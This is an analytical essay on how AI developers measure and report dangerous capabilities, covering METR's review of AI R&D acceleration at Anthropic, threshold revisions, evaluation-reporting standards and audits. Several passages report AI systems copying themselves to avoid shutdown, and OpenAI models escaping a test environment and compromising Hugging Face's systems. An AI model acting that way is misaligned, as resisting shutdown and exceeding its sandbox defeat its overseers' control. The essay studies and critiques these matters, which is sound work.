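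### How to measure a doubling

Productivity is a poor measure of the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But an experiment that takes an hour to write may still need a week of computing. If half of a project's time goes on work that becomes 12 times faster and the other half on waiting for results, the project is only about 1.8 times faster. The policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity.

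Anthropic's main public measure is the AECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Analysts can plot each model's score by date and compare how fast scores rose in two periods. If they rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, the acceleration would be 1.9-fold.

How close Anthropic is to the threshold depends on the baseline. The policy compares the current pace both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose that AI is responsible for 80% of the increase from 10 points a year to 19. Without AI, the company would now be gaining 11.8 points a year, so the current pace is 1.6 times that. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach almost 27 points a year, 2.7 times the old rate, before it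 was double the pace expected without AI. The company could therefore seem almost at the threshold if its current pace is compared with its past pace, but well below it if the comparison is with the pace expected today without AI.

Finding a past period without AI help is also difficult. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but Claude was already running code for Anthropic's engineers in 2025. If that sped up research, the baseline is too high and the comparison understates the acceleration.

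Benchmarks are also becoming less informative. Anthropic's clearest tests of AI research ability are saturated, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR has the same difficulty with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says in its full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

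### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that its research was accelerating, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

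METR saw both the private and public versions of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These conclusions are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to trigger a response before the danger is high. Zinner reports that one set of figures in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97 by METR's calculation, and that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

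"Less than a factor of two" accurately described Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, but the uncertainty in either the measurement or the baseline was much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The true value might already have passed two, and Anthropic gave readers false reassurance by leaving that out.

METR's review was part of a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did it. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

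METR reached several estimates of the acceleration.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

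The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows how much the result also depends on the method, particularly on what METR assumed about how widely the test questions vary in difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR said the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

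This evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. The main analysis has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can neither establish nor rule out a doubling. If Anthropic had to show that it was below the threshold before relaxing, this evidence would not be nearly enough.

A doubling also has to come substantially from AI and seem likely to lead to further acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump followed by normal progress, rather than a lasting trend. (RSI stands for recursive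 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Scores from unreleased models make this explanation much less plausible. Outsiders would have had trouble checking this in August, when *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had an unreleased model that appeared stronger than its best public one.

The findings apply to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR was unsure how far they applied to other work. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". News reports tended to omit these qualifications. AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which exaggerates both how much METR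 measured and how sure it was.

### What METR could not show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on what was missing. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic improvement, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

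Anthropic said it withheld the missing details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its compliance with the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, since spreading methods for faster AI research would be unlikely to improve safety. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular one serves. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A confidential government inspection could test the conclusion without giving the details to rivals.

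Some smaller limits also affect how far readers can rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Readers have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

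### "May imminently meet" and then met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. The best record of its changing position is its prospectus, the document a company uses to inform investors about risks. Zinner compared three versions of it.

In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. In the second, on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

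The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. According to Zinner, the card stated that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. METR (2026), which had tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, reached a similar view on 23 September. It found the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

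Both of Anthropic's statements can be true. The system card covered one model, while the prospectus covered the company's pace and the models it expected to build. Several models together might double a company's pace even if none could do so alone, or the company might expect its next model to complete a doubling that the current one had only begun.

Even so, someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important finding. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled the section of a review on this threat "We Are Being Gaslit Here". That is harsh, because the two statements are compatible, but the card should have told readers that the company might soon declare the threshold met by another route.

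The same problem had arisen ten weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". Matching the trend is reassuring only if the trend is safe. When the trend is an acceleration, a series of models can take the company over the threshold even if each one matches the trend.

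Some people thought Anthropic was late. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her personal reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Most researchers in METR's review leaned the other way, but they were judging July and Cotra was writing after the October assessment, so the two views don't contradict each other.

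### Acting on a forecast

There is a good argument for letting a determination rest on a forecast. If Anthropic had to observe a full year of doubled progress before reporting it, it would already have made the progress that used to take two years. Benchmark trends are always late in this way because they measure models whose research is already finished. The prospectus acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators".

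Faster progress also makes a safety buffer measured in months run out sooner. In the earlier example, the developer had to set its alarm nine months of progress below the dangerous level. If its pace doubles, that buffer will last only four and a half months, so the developer has to double the buffer before the faster pace shows up in its data.

Forecasts of acceleration have a poor record so far. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both forecasts were too low, which supports acting early. But experts can be badly wrong about the size of the speedup, so a forecast deserves at least as much scrutiny as a test result.

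Anthropic's forecast can't get that scrutiny yet. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but wasn't allowed to describe them. Without a date and a number, no later observation could show that the determination was mistaken. Anthropic could fix this without revealing its methods, for example by publishing a range for its AECI score in six months, or by lodging the forecast with METR and releasing it once the models are out.

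### What the determination triggered

When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, it paused work on the model within a day. Anthropic announced no comparable step after its own determination. In its prospectus, it said that it was "evaluating the implications" and still assessing the data, and that it would report more later. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

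In the policy, Anthropic commits to respond to the threshold by pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap. Under one goal, called "eyes on everything", it plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. This addresses a real danger, since the prospectus warns that the company may lose sight of processes that people then find difficult to understand or control. Other goals are ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and an internal search for ways around its safeguards that finds more than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme do.

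Anthropic had already set itself most of these goals in February, so the determination mainly makes them more urgent. The stronger measures are recommendations for the industry. They include a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, and security that can stop states from stealing model weights. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A threshold that triggers work towards protections gives the company a reason to act, but it gives outsiders much less assurance than one that requires the protections to be in place.

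### Correcting a bad measure or avoiding a duty

Developers often have to revise a threshold as their models approach it, because that is when they discover its flaws. They also have the most to gain from moving it then, so readers can't tell from the timing alone why they moved it.

Anthropic's other revision in the August report is more troubling. The Next Web reports that the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might significantly help people trying to make these weapons but did not meet the new threshold, so the revision may have changed the result.

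The new wording may still have been an improvement. Jackson and colleagues complained that phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce, and "significantly help" has the same fault. In its September system card, Anthropic justifies the new wording by saying that the scarcity of expert talent limits the development of novel weapons. If that is right, a model that makes experts somewhat faster adds little danger until it can replace the experts attackers can't recruit. But the revision also seems to have made the definition harder to meet, which wasn't necessary to make it clearer.

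Evidence about the old measure would help separate the two explanations. A trial could give skilled people a model's help on a harmless design task. If they still failed because they lacked one rare kind of expertise, the result would support Anthropic's new wording. If they succeeded even though the model could not replace any expert, the old wording would have been the better warning. Anthropic could also publish a determination under both wordings for at least one more model, so readers could see how much of any change came from the definition.

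An outside reviewer could also check the record of the decision to see whether staff proposed the change before they knew how the next model would score, and whether anyone recommended a lower threshold as well as a higher one. A company that only wants a better measure can keep the existing safeguards until it has tested the new measure. If it relaxed them on the day the definition changed, that would suggest that cost was the motive.

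On these criteria, the research threshold is a mixed case. Anthropic allowed the threshold to be met by forecast and then declared it met, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted to avoid the finding. But by then it had dropped the implied pause and the promise of an affirmative case, so the finding had much lighter consequences for the company. Williams and Freund had reported Anthropic's argument that burdensome consequences discourage a company from declaring a threshold crossed. The November determination is what one would expect if that argument is right, and it may well be more honest than anything the old policy would have produced. Whether it also improves safety depends on whether Anthropic finishes its monitoring and security work before the models it is forecasting arrive.

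## What published reports disclose, overstate and leave out

In November 2026, readers of Anthropic's system card could have formed a very different idea of how close the company was to its own threshold than readers of its prospectus. Few people outside a developer see its red-line evaluations, so the rest rely on documents the developer writes. Even a good test can mislead them if the document omits how testers ran it or what a different score would have meant.

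### What STREAM asks a report to state

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how published reports cover benchmark tests in chemistry and biology. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and they proposed it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | What a report has to state |
|---|---|
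| Threat relevance | Which danger and which kind of attacker the test concerns, which scores would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction | How many questions there are and in what format, where the marking scheme came from, and how reliable the human or AI graders were |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and computing limits applied |
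| Results | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions |
| Baselines | How well people did, who they were and what help they had, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded and why, what would have changed its mind, what it expects next, how long it had to think, and who disagreed |

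A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version. All the information has to be in one document so that readers don't have to search for it. For example, if a benchmark's creators published human scores elsewhere, the developer must repeat them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

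STREAM grades only how well developers report a test. A developer could get full marks for a bad test by telling readers enough to see that it is bad. This limit keeps the standard practical, because two graders can usually agree on whether a report gives the number of questions but might disagree about whether the questions are good. A high grade is therefore no evidence that a model is safe, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it that way.

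### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers graded separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

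OpenAI met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but on only 8 of 22 for another test in the same report. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The companies often left out different things. All three used versions of SecureBio's virology test, for example, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores. Of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' overall count, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company, so developers could improve a lot just by copying one another's reporting practices.

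The omissions could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI gave the virology test in an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. In the format that SecureBio later recommended, where the model must identify every true statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

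Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to the same chart, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and scored about the same on the other three. They disclose that the experts took a harder format of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

Anthropic's report mentioned 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether they tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, which have very different implications for danger. A developer can publish one question at little risk by blacking out the pathogen's name.

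No company gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have falsified its conclusion. The study covers only three reports from a ten-week period, and all three of its authors helped write the standard they applied. They accept that reasonable people could have graded some items differently.

### Strong scores and a safe conclusion

The most serious of these gaps is the failure to state what results would have proved a report's conclusion wrong. In its o3 report, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of the four tests OpenAI described, and OpenAI considered the remaining one nearly saturated. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below the High threshold, and it didn't explain what score would have put the model above it.

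The other companies did much the same. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet reliably help people through the main bottlenecks, but it reported scores only from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under its lighter safeguards and listed thresholds for many tests, but mostly didn't explain what crossing one would mean or which tests had determined its decision. For hacking, OpenAI argued that its models did not solve professional-level puzzles often enough, but one of its products had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what rate would be enough.

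In each case the report gives high scores and a verdict of "below the threshold", but no rule that connects the two. If any score could have led to the same verdict, the scores aren't evidence for it. The models may not have been dangerous, but the reports didn't establish that.

Success at a proxy task never proves danger, so a model with expert-level scores may still be below the threshold. But if only failure on a proxy task is informative, and o3 mostly succeeded, then OpenAI needed other evidence to conclude that o3 was below the threshold. Active Site's later trial, which included o3, gives that conclusion some support, though it couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

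Another reply is that experts weigh all the evidence together and can't reduce their judgement to a formula in advance. Reed and colleagues take this seriously, and suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results that would have signalled a higher risk, without committing to follow it. This seems a fair compromise, because a panel that weighs the evidence should be able to describe at least one combination of results that would have changed its mind.

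### What later reports do better

Reporting has improved since then. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives an indicative threshold for each biology test, so readers can check whether the model reached each one. They still can't tell what evidence would end the model's precautionary High classification.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is part of a comparison of companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It credits an Anthropic system card with describing its helpful-only models, its human and AI baselines, and the scores that would rule an ability in or out. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes prompts from its chemical and biological tests, one of which tells the model to act as a highly skilled biologist helping a colleague. Reed and colleagues had looked for this kind of elicitation detail and not found it.

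The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that the developer ran every automated benchmark three times, gives the limit on output tokens, and explains that on three of the biology tests an AI judge classified refusals separately from wrong answers. It also compares Beam with twelve other open models. McCaslin and colleagues allow such comparisons for developers that can't afford human trials, but they warn that each new model may look unremarkable beside the last one while the whole group moves towards a dangerous level.

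These examples suggest that companies have become more open about their scores than about their decision rules, though they are not a repeat of the 2025 count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) praised Anthropic's elicitation and OpenAI's external testing, but it asked Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk and urged OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group.

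### "Surpassed the self-replicating red line"

Researchers outside the companies can also claim more danger than they measured. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed a line that developers widely regard as critical. They had built the systems on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which were smaller and less capable than the leading models. They warned that such systems could lead to "an uncontrolled population of AIs" and eventually collude against people.

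The experiment tested whether a model with suitable software around it could produce a working copy of itself in a setting the researchers had prepared. The phrase suggests much more, a model that can spread through the world's computers and that nobody can stop. Anyone can download the weights of both models, and people who run them routinely copy those files. To spread on its own, a model would also have to find other computers, pay for them or break into them, keep its access, and survive attempts to shut it down. Pan and colleagues do report that the systems could use copying to avoid a shutdown and to create chains of copies. That makes the finding more worrying, but the experiment still didn't test most of those obstacles.

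A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defends the claim by pointing out that earlier evaluations tested only separate parts of the process. Testing a whole task has an advantage, since a model might manage every part and still fail to put them together. But a whole task can be easy, and completing it doesn't show that the model could complete a harder one in the real world.

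AISI's benchmark RepliBench tests more of what the real threat would require, such as obtaining computing power independently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of the relevant abilities were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". According to Transformer's news article about the report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. AISI labels the tasks "simplified self-replication" even in a chart.

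AISI therefore claimed less than the Fudan team had, although it had tested newer models and found rapid progress. It specified which steps are missing, so readers can revise their view when a model masters one. They may already have reason to do so, because AISI's figures date from 2025 and, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The break-in was not self-replication, but it involved the kind of access that AISI had found models bad at obtaining. Careful claims about self-replication still deserve consideration, even though a 2024 claim was exaggerated.

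### Old models and claims about "AI"

A paper can also understate what AI can do by testing an old or poorly equipped model and drawing a conclusion about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor measured how common this is in academic research. From 112,303 records dated January 2022 to April 2026, they used an AI model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education.

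Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores makes it possible to compare the best model tested in 12,668 of these papers with the best one publicly available at the time. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in these papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024.

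The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave the date of the tests. For the rest, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a full year and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay. The typical paper was behind under every assumption they tried. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The true figure may therefore be much closer to 4 than to 10, although researchers who record their dates may also be more careful about choosing a recent model.

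The descriptions were often too broad as well. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts presented their conclusions as applying to AI in general, and that this was becoming more common. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their main model.

About 9% of the papers in fields where one would expect a human comparison had all the main faults: they tested a model at least a generation behind, either used weak elicitation or left out important settings, and generalised to AI without comparing it with people. Under a looser definition, the share was 37%.

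Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested older models than papers with positive ones, but the data didn't support this. The data therefore give little reason to suspect researchers of choosing weak models to find failures.

The same habit can falsely reassure readers about a red line, although most of these papers have nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. An official who reads that "AI cannot guide laboratory work" needs to know which AI was tested, when, and with what tools. Hong and colleagues made the date hard to overlook by putting "Mid-2025" in the title of their laboratory trial.

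### Who gains from which mistake

Some reports mislead because they were written in a hurry. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers produce reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and that before some past releases safety teams had only hours or days to consider the results. STREAM therefore asks companies to disclose how long their teams had. Haste can cause errors in either direction, but a team that finds a worrying result late has a reason to hope it is a mistake.

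Developers also have conflicting incentives when they report results. Customers and investors like to hear that a model is the most capable yet, but a finding that it is over a threshold brings costs and scrutiny. The easiest way to serve both incentives is to promote the scores in the launch announcement and play them down in the safety section. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard summaries of test results, stresses that evaluation reporting "is not a marketing exercise". McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from ordinary benchmarking in which companies tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular test, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. They worry that the same could happen in safety testing.

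The most serious conflict of interest is that a company sets its own threshold, chooses the tests, judges the result and bears the cost of the response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

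These scores rate written promises, so they don't show how carefully a company behaves. Some practices from nuclear power may also not suit a much younger industry. However, Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

Academics and campaigners also have an incentive to overstate results, because a title that announces a crossed red line will attract more readers than one about copying files in a test environment. Published research also lags behind the newest models. Researchers may find those models expensive or unavailable, and journals can take months to publish results. Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost and publishing delays as possible explanations for the lag, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

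### Thresholds in advance, two sets of scores and error bars

Publishing a threshold beforehand, or filing it with an outside body, is the best protection against moving it after seeing the score. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer registers in advance that scoring below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, on a multiple-choice laboratory test would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence for that ability, and more testing would be needed.

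Registering a threshold in advance keeps a developer from changing it unnoticed, but doesn't ensure that the threshold is good. If no model could ever reach 0.600 on the AAV test, that would be a bad threshold even if OpenAI had chosen it honestly and in advance. Developers also need to be able to change their interpretation when they learn something new, and STREAM permits this as long as they acknowledge the change.

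STREAM also asks developers to estimate how far better elicitation might raise a model's performance over the next three to six months, or over one to two years if they plan to release the weights. They should also predict when one of their models might reach the next threshold. Readers can later check these forecasts and learn how much to trust the forecaster. They can't check Anthropic's November determination this way because it included no date or number.

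In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues call for companies to publish results both with and without safeguards. They tested four older models on chemistry knowledge and then on dangerous requests built from the same questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky from their knowledge scores alone, and readers who saw only the refusal rates wouldn't have known how much o1 could reveal if someone got past its safeguards.

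Bowen and colleagues had no access to model versions without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. A company can test a helpful-only model directly, but removing refusals can make a model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. A company should therefore publish both scores and judge the model's ability by the higher one.

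Error bars are the easiest improvement to make, but readers need to know which errors they cover. Suppose a test has 50 questions, and a model reliably gets 25 right and 25 wrong. The score will be 50% however many times the developer repeats the test, so an interval based only on the variation between runs will have zero width. But the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind is still about 14 percentage points either way. Neither interval accounts for errors caused by weak prompts or by a proxy task that has little to do with the real danger.

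### What has to stay secret, and who can check it

A fully transparent report on a biological weapons evaluation could help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into three levels. It recommends that companies publish general methods, main findings, limitations and a redacted sample question. Under its tiers, they would share complete threat models and detailed methods only with trusted experts and agencies, and keep specific vulnerabilities and training data private.

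The forum's member companies put the details of elicitation in the middle level, although many of the experts they consulted wanted them public. This conflicts with STREAM, which asks for as much of this detail as a company can safely release. For details too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then states in the report that it has seen them and whether the work was adequate. Readers then have to trust that body, rather than the developer alone.

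Secrecy is harder to deal with when it depends on the result. The forum suggests that a developer might keep most details private when a model crosses a threshold, and reports that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. Both positions are reasonable, since a description of a dangerous ability may help attackers and a claim of safety needs scrutiny. But together they produce a public record that describes reassuring tests in detail and worrying ones in a sentence. Researchers who rely on that record could easily underestimate how capable models are.

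Outside testers can see more, but usually only for a short time. SecureBio had early versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026 and found that the model outscored all of SecureBio's human experts on written questions. Its results on longer tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio follows an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and publishes its own reports when it thinks transparency requires them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the European code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. They propose three levels, from using the model with minimal information about it to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information. If reports stated the level of access, readers could judge how much weight to give an outside tester's failure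 to find a danger.

Testing a model doesn't reveal whether the company ignored a dissenting employee or stopped an evaluation early. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its records, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Of their four levels of assurance, level 1 is the best of current practice. They recommend that the leading companies soon reach level 2, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

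Auditors can also have conflicts of interest, especially if the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies, other ways of paying for audits, and a non-profit to oversee auditors under government-approved standards. They also want audit findings to lapse when the underlying conditions change, since a new model version can make a conclusion outdated within days. Even a thorough audit may leave the public with little to check, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its best evidence. But a conclusion from an outsider who has seen the redacted evidence is still worth more than one from the company alone.

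### One result written up in three ways

Heron is an invented model. Its developer tests it on 50 simulated company networks that nobody is defending, and decides beforehand that breaking into 20% of them with one attempt each would suggest that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Heron breaks into 8 networks, or 16%, with one attempt at each, and 17 with five attempts at each. The previous model broke into 4 with one attempt at each, and a typical security professional breaks into 15.

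An alarming headline such as "AI hacking power doubles as new model breaks into one in three company networks" could mislead even though every number in it has a basis in the test. The doubling comes from single attempts and could easily be chance, the "one in three" comes from five attempts, and the headline omits that the networks were simulated and undefended.

The developer might write: "Heron scored 16%, below our 20% threshold and about half the level of a human professional. We conclude that it does not have dangerous hacking capability." The numbers are correct, but the developer has left out the repeated attempts and the uncertainty, and has treated a score slightly below the threshold as proof that Heron lacks the ability.

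A disciplined version would take a paragraph:

"We tested Heron without refusal training on 50 simulated company networks that nobody was defending. With one attempt at each, it broke into 8 (16%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 29%). With five attempts, it broke into 17, which matters if an attacker can retry unnoticed. Before testing, we decided that a 20% success rate on a single attempt would be a sign that a model may be over our threshold. Heron's true rate could be above 20%, so we are adding the safeguards. We would reconsider if it broke into no more than 28 of 200 new networks, because the upper end of the interval would then be below 20%. We have not tested it against active defenders, and a larger computing budget might raise its score. An outside evaluator has seen our prompts and tools and confirms this account."
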